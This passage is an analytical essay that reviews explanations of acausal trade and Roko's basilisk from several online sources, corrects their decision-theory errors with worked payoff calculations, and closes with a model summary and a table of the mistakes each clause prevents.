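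The student should now place the apple only if 50pd > 1. If there is a 10% chance that the descendants exist, d must be more than 0.2. The original example seems plausible largely because the descendants can look at the spot, which is much easier than predicting what an unknown student will do.

The post's comparison with prayer has the same weakness. Believers usually suppose that God hears them, in which case an answer would be an effect of the prayer. The post passes the bargaining check because it correctly says that a trade can take place without negotiation or verification. It also states the condition that matters: you act if and only if I do.

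### How much the agents must know

The LessWrong entry passes the simulation check. It lists four ways in which an agent might predict its partner:

- It might know or guess the partner's source code.
- It might know that the partner's mind is similar to its own.
- It might simulate the partner, or work out the partner's behaviour analytically.
- It might know only that the partner is a powerful optimiser with certain goals.

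The last one claims too much. The entry argues that cooperating is optimal under certain assumptions, because if one agent could do best by defecting, so could the other, and both would then lose. But two powerful optimisers that follow causal decision theory would both defect, however well they knew each other's goals. An agent also needs a reason to think that its partner's choice is linked to its own.

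The entry is too strict when it says that agents cooperate because each knows the other can predict it "very well". In the give-or-withhold game, if B certainly exists, it has to be right only a little more than two thirds of the time. The sentence should read: "The agents cooperate because each thinks their choices are linked strongly enough, given the stakes."

CodeSOTA's explainer could suggest to readers that the agents must be copies, because it starts with "two perfect reasoners" and a game against a perfect clone. Each player gets 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect, while a lone defector gets 5 and the other player gets nothing. Suppose the other player makes the same move as me with probability x, whatever I choose. Cooperating is worth 3x, and defecting is worth 5(1 − x) + x, or 5 − 4x. Cooperating is better if x is above 5/7, or about 71%. The explainer could add, "A perfect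 clone makes the reasoning easiest to see, but cooperating can still be better when the other player is only likely to make the same move."

The clone game also doesn't show why anyone would call this trade, since the players don't have different things to offer. The LessWrong entry has a better example, in which agent T values time and agent S values space. Neither knows in advance which resource will be plentiful where it ends up. Suppose each is equally likely to end up in either kind of place, and gets 10 from a place that suits it and 1 from a place that doesn't. If each keeps whatever it finds, T expects 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 1 = 5.5. If each gives unsuitable places to the other, T expects 5 from its own place and 5 from S's, for a total of 10. S gains just as much. Neither makes an offer or a threat, so the example passes both of those checks.

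T gives up its place by running S's program there, as its side of the trade with S. Readers could mistake this for the simulation that other accounts describe, which is run to find out what the other agent will do.

### Which theories allow it

The LessWrong entry calls acausal trade "a special case of Updateless decision theory", but acausal trade is something agents might do, not a theory about how to choose. The entry also leaves out evidential decision theory, even though it explains that an agent's decision is "strong Bayesian evidence" of what the other will do, which is what an agent following evidential decision theory considers. The sentence should read "Updateless decision theory can recommend acausal trade, and so can functional and evidential decision theory."

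CodeSOTA's explainer also omits EDT. It bases acausal trade on "decision theories like TDT or FDT" (TDT is timeless decision theory, which Yudkowsky developed before FDT). It adds that CDT "cannot support acausal trade". This is nearly right, but a CDT agent may have a reason to give if it suspects that its partner is simulating it. "Causal decision theory usually rejects acausal trade" would be safer. The explainer does make clear that the dispute between the theories is unsettled, which many short accounts omit.

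### Accounts of the basilisk

CodeSOTA also has an explainer on Roko's basilisk, which fails two checks. In it, the AI "reaches back through time" by torturing simulated copies of people, an ability the explainer attributes to acausal trade. A reader new to the subject would conclude that acausal trade is a way to change the past and is typically used to threaten people. Envisioning's glossary entry on the basilisk makes a similar mistake when it describes an AI able to "simulate or influence past events".

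Torturing a simulated copy would happen in the future and would not change the past. A corrected summary would read, "The AI would not affect the past, but people who foresaw its policy might help build it to avoid punishment." This is called acausal blackmail, not acausal trade.

The explainer illustrates the idea with two agents who "reason identically". That fits its clone game, but a human and a superintelligence do not reason identically, so the basilisk would have to depend on prediction instead. The explainer correctly concludes that the basilisk is not a genuine threat, but one of its reasons is that a rational AI might not be petty enough to want revenge. Roko's AI was supposed to punish people as an incentive, not for revenge. A better objection is that people know too little about a future AI for their behavior to depend on whether it would actually be willing to punish them.

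Defector's *What If We Could Have A Future?* (2026) tells the story of the basilisk without mentioning decision theory or trade. It therefore doesn't present the basilisk as the typical acausal trade, and correctly describes people reacting to what they expect. But in its version, once the AI exists, it "could then decide to punish" those who did not help. If the AI decides only then, and nobody could have predicted the decision, it gives nobody an earlier incentive to help. The sentence should say that the AI "might have a policy, which people could foresee, of punishing those who did not help". The article also presents the basilisk as an argument for building the AI, although Roko used it to argue against doing so. The article's main complaint, that AI developers treat their technology as inevitable, doesn't depend on the basilisk.

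*A few misconceptions surrounding Roko's basilisk*, a 2015 post by Rob Bensinger, suggests that retellings may go wrong because Roko's argument was dense and continued in the comments, and because people are tempted to turn a strange idea into the nearest religious one. RationalWiki, for example, introduced it as "a futurist version of Pascal's wager". The comparison captures the fear of a huge punishment, but it can distract from whether the AI would have any reason to punish.

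### Corrections that go too far

Someone who has learned to spot these mistakes may overcorrect and say that simulation never matters. *Acausal normalcy* could be misread this way, because Critch promises to "refute" the story in which civilisations negotiate through nested simulations. Critch's specific claim is that simulations are "not the most efficient way" to reach an agreement, which is compatible with some agents using them, especially when a partner's program is easier to run than to prove anything about. An accurate correction is: "Acausal trade does not require simulation, but simulation is one way to make a prediction."

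The claim that the size of the universe is irrelevant is also too strong. Size isn't part of the definition of acausal trade, but it can determine whether cooperating is worthwhile. In the earlier model with a million agents, I did better by cooperating. With the same mix of values and the same weak links, but fewer than about 94,000 agents, I should defect. A corrected line could read, "Two rooms are enough for acausal trade, but weak links may need a large world to matter."

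Some people reassure worried readers by saying that acausal threats are impossible. Yudkowsky's remarks don't show this, though they may seem to. RationalWiki's article on the basilisk quotes him as saying that "rational agents ignore blackmail threats" according to the kind of decision theory he helped to develop. That claim is about how a target should respond, not whether anyone would make a threat or carry one out. In the same passage, he puts the probability that a friendly AI would torture people for not helping to create it at about zero, which leaves open what an unfriendly AI might do. According to LessWrong, several decision algorithms can follow through on acausal threats, but this doesn't mean that such threats would work on agents using those algorithms. A careful writer could say, "Acausal threats are possible in principle, but a threatener gains nothing from a target it knows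 will refuse."

Finally, some writers make the idea sound too ordinary. *Who's afraid of acausal trades* describes acausal trades as "just trades where the information channel is unusually indirect", and advises traders to discount what they hope to receive according to how certain they are of receiving it. By this rule, A should give to a B that is 90% likely to give regardless of what A does, because A's expected gain of 3 × 0.9 = 2.7 is more than the 1 it gives up. But B's generosity alone gives A no reason to give, as the give-or-withhold game showed.

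The LessWrong entry is more careful and says only that ordinary trade "can be analyzed acausally". One can ask which policy for buying and selling does best across all the situations an agent might face, including those in which people make promises. But a shopkeeper who hands over bread after receiving a coin is still responding to the coin. The corrected comparison is: "Acausal trade involves uncertainty, as ordinary trade does, but neither side's act causes the other to respond."

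### A model summary

The following summary passes all five checks and avoids the four overcorrections.

> Acausal trade is a proposed form of cooperation between agents who have no causal contact. Each gives something up to do what the other values, because it expects the other's choice to be linked to its own. The choices may be linked because the agents reason alike or predict each other, with or without simulation, but neither choice causes the other. The agents could be in separate universes or separate rooms, though a larger world offers more possible partners. They make no offers, so each must work out the terms alone. Both should gain compared with ignoring each other, which rules out threats. Such trade can be rational under evidential and functional decision theory, but generally not under causal decision theory. Nobody knows whether it ever happens.

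| Clause | Mistake it prevents |
|---|---|
| "it expects the other's choice to be linked to its own" | Treating it as charity, or as ordinary trade under uncertainty |
| "neither choice causes the other" | Backward causation |
| "reason alike or predict each other, with or without simulation" | Requiring simulation, or dismissing it |
| "separate universes or separate rooms" | Requiring a multiverse |
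| "a larger world offers more possible partners" | Treating the size of the universe as irrelevant |
| "They make no offers" | Literal bargaining |
| "Both should gain compared with ignoring each other" | Confusing an exchange with blackmail, without claiming that threats are impossible |
| "Evidential and functional decision theory can support such trade" | Tying the idea to updateless decision theory alone |
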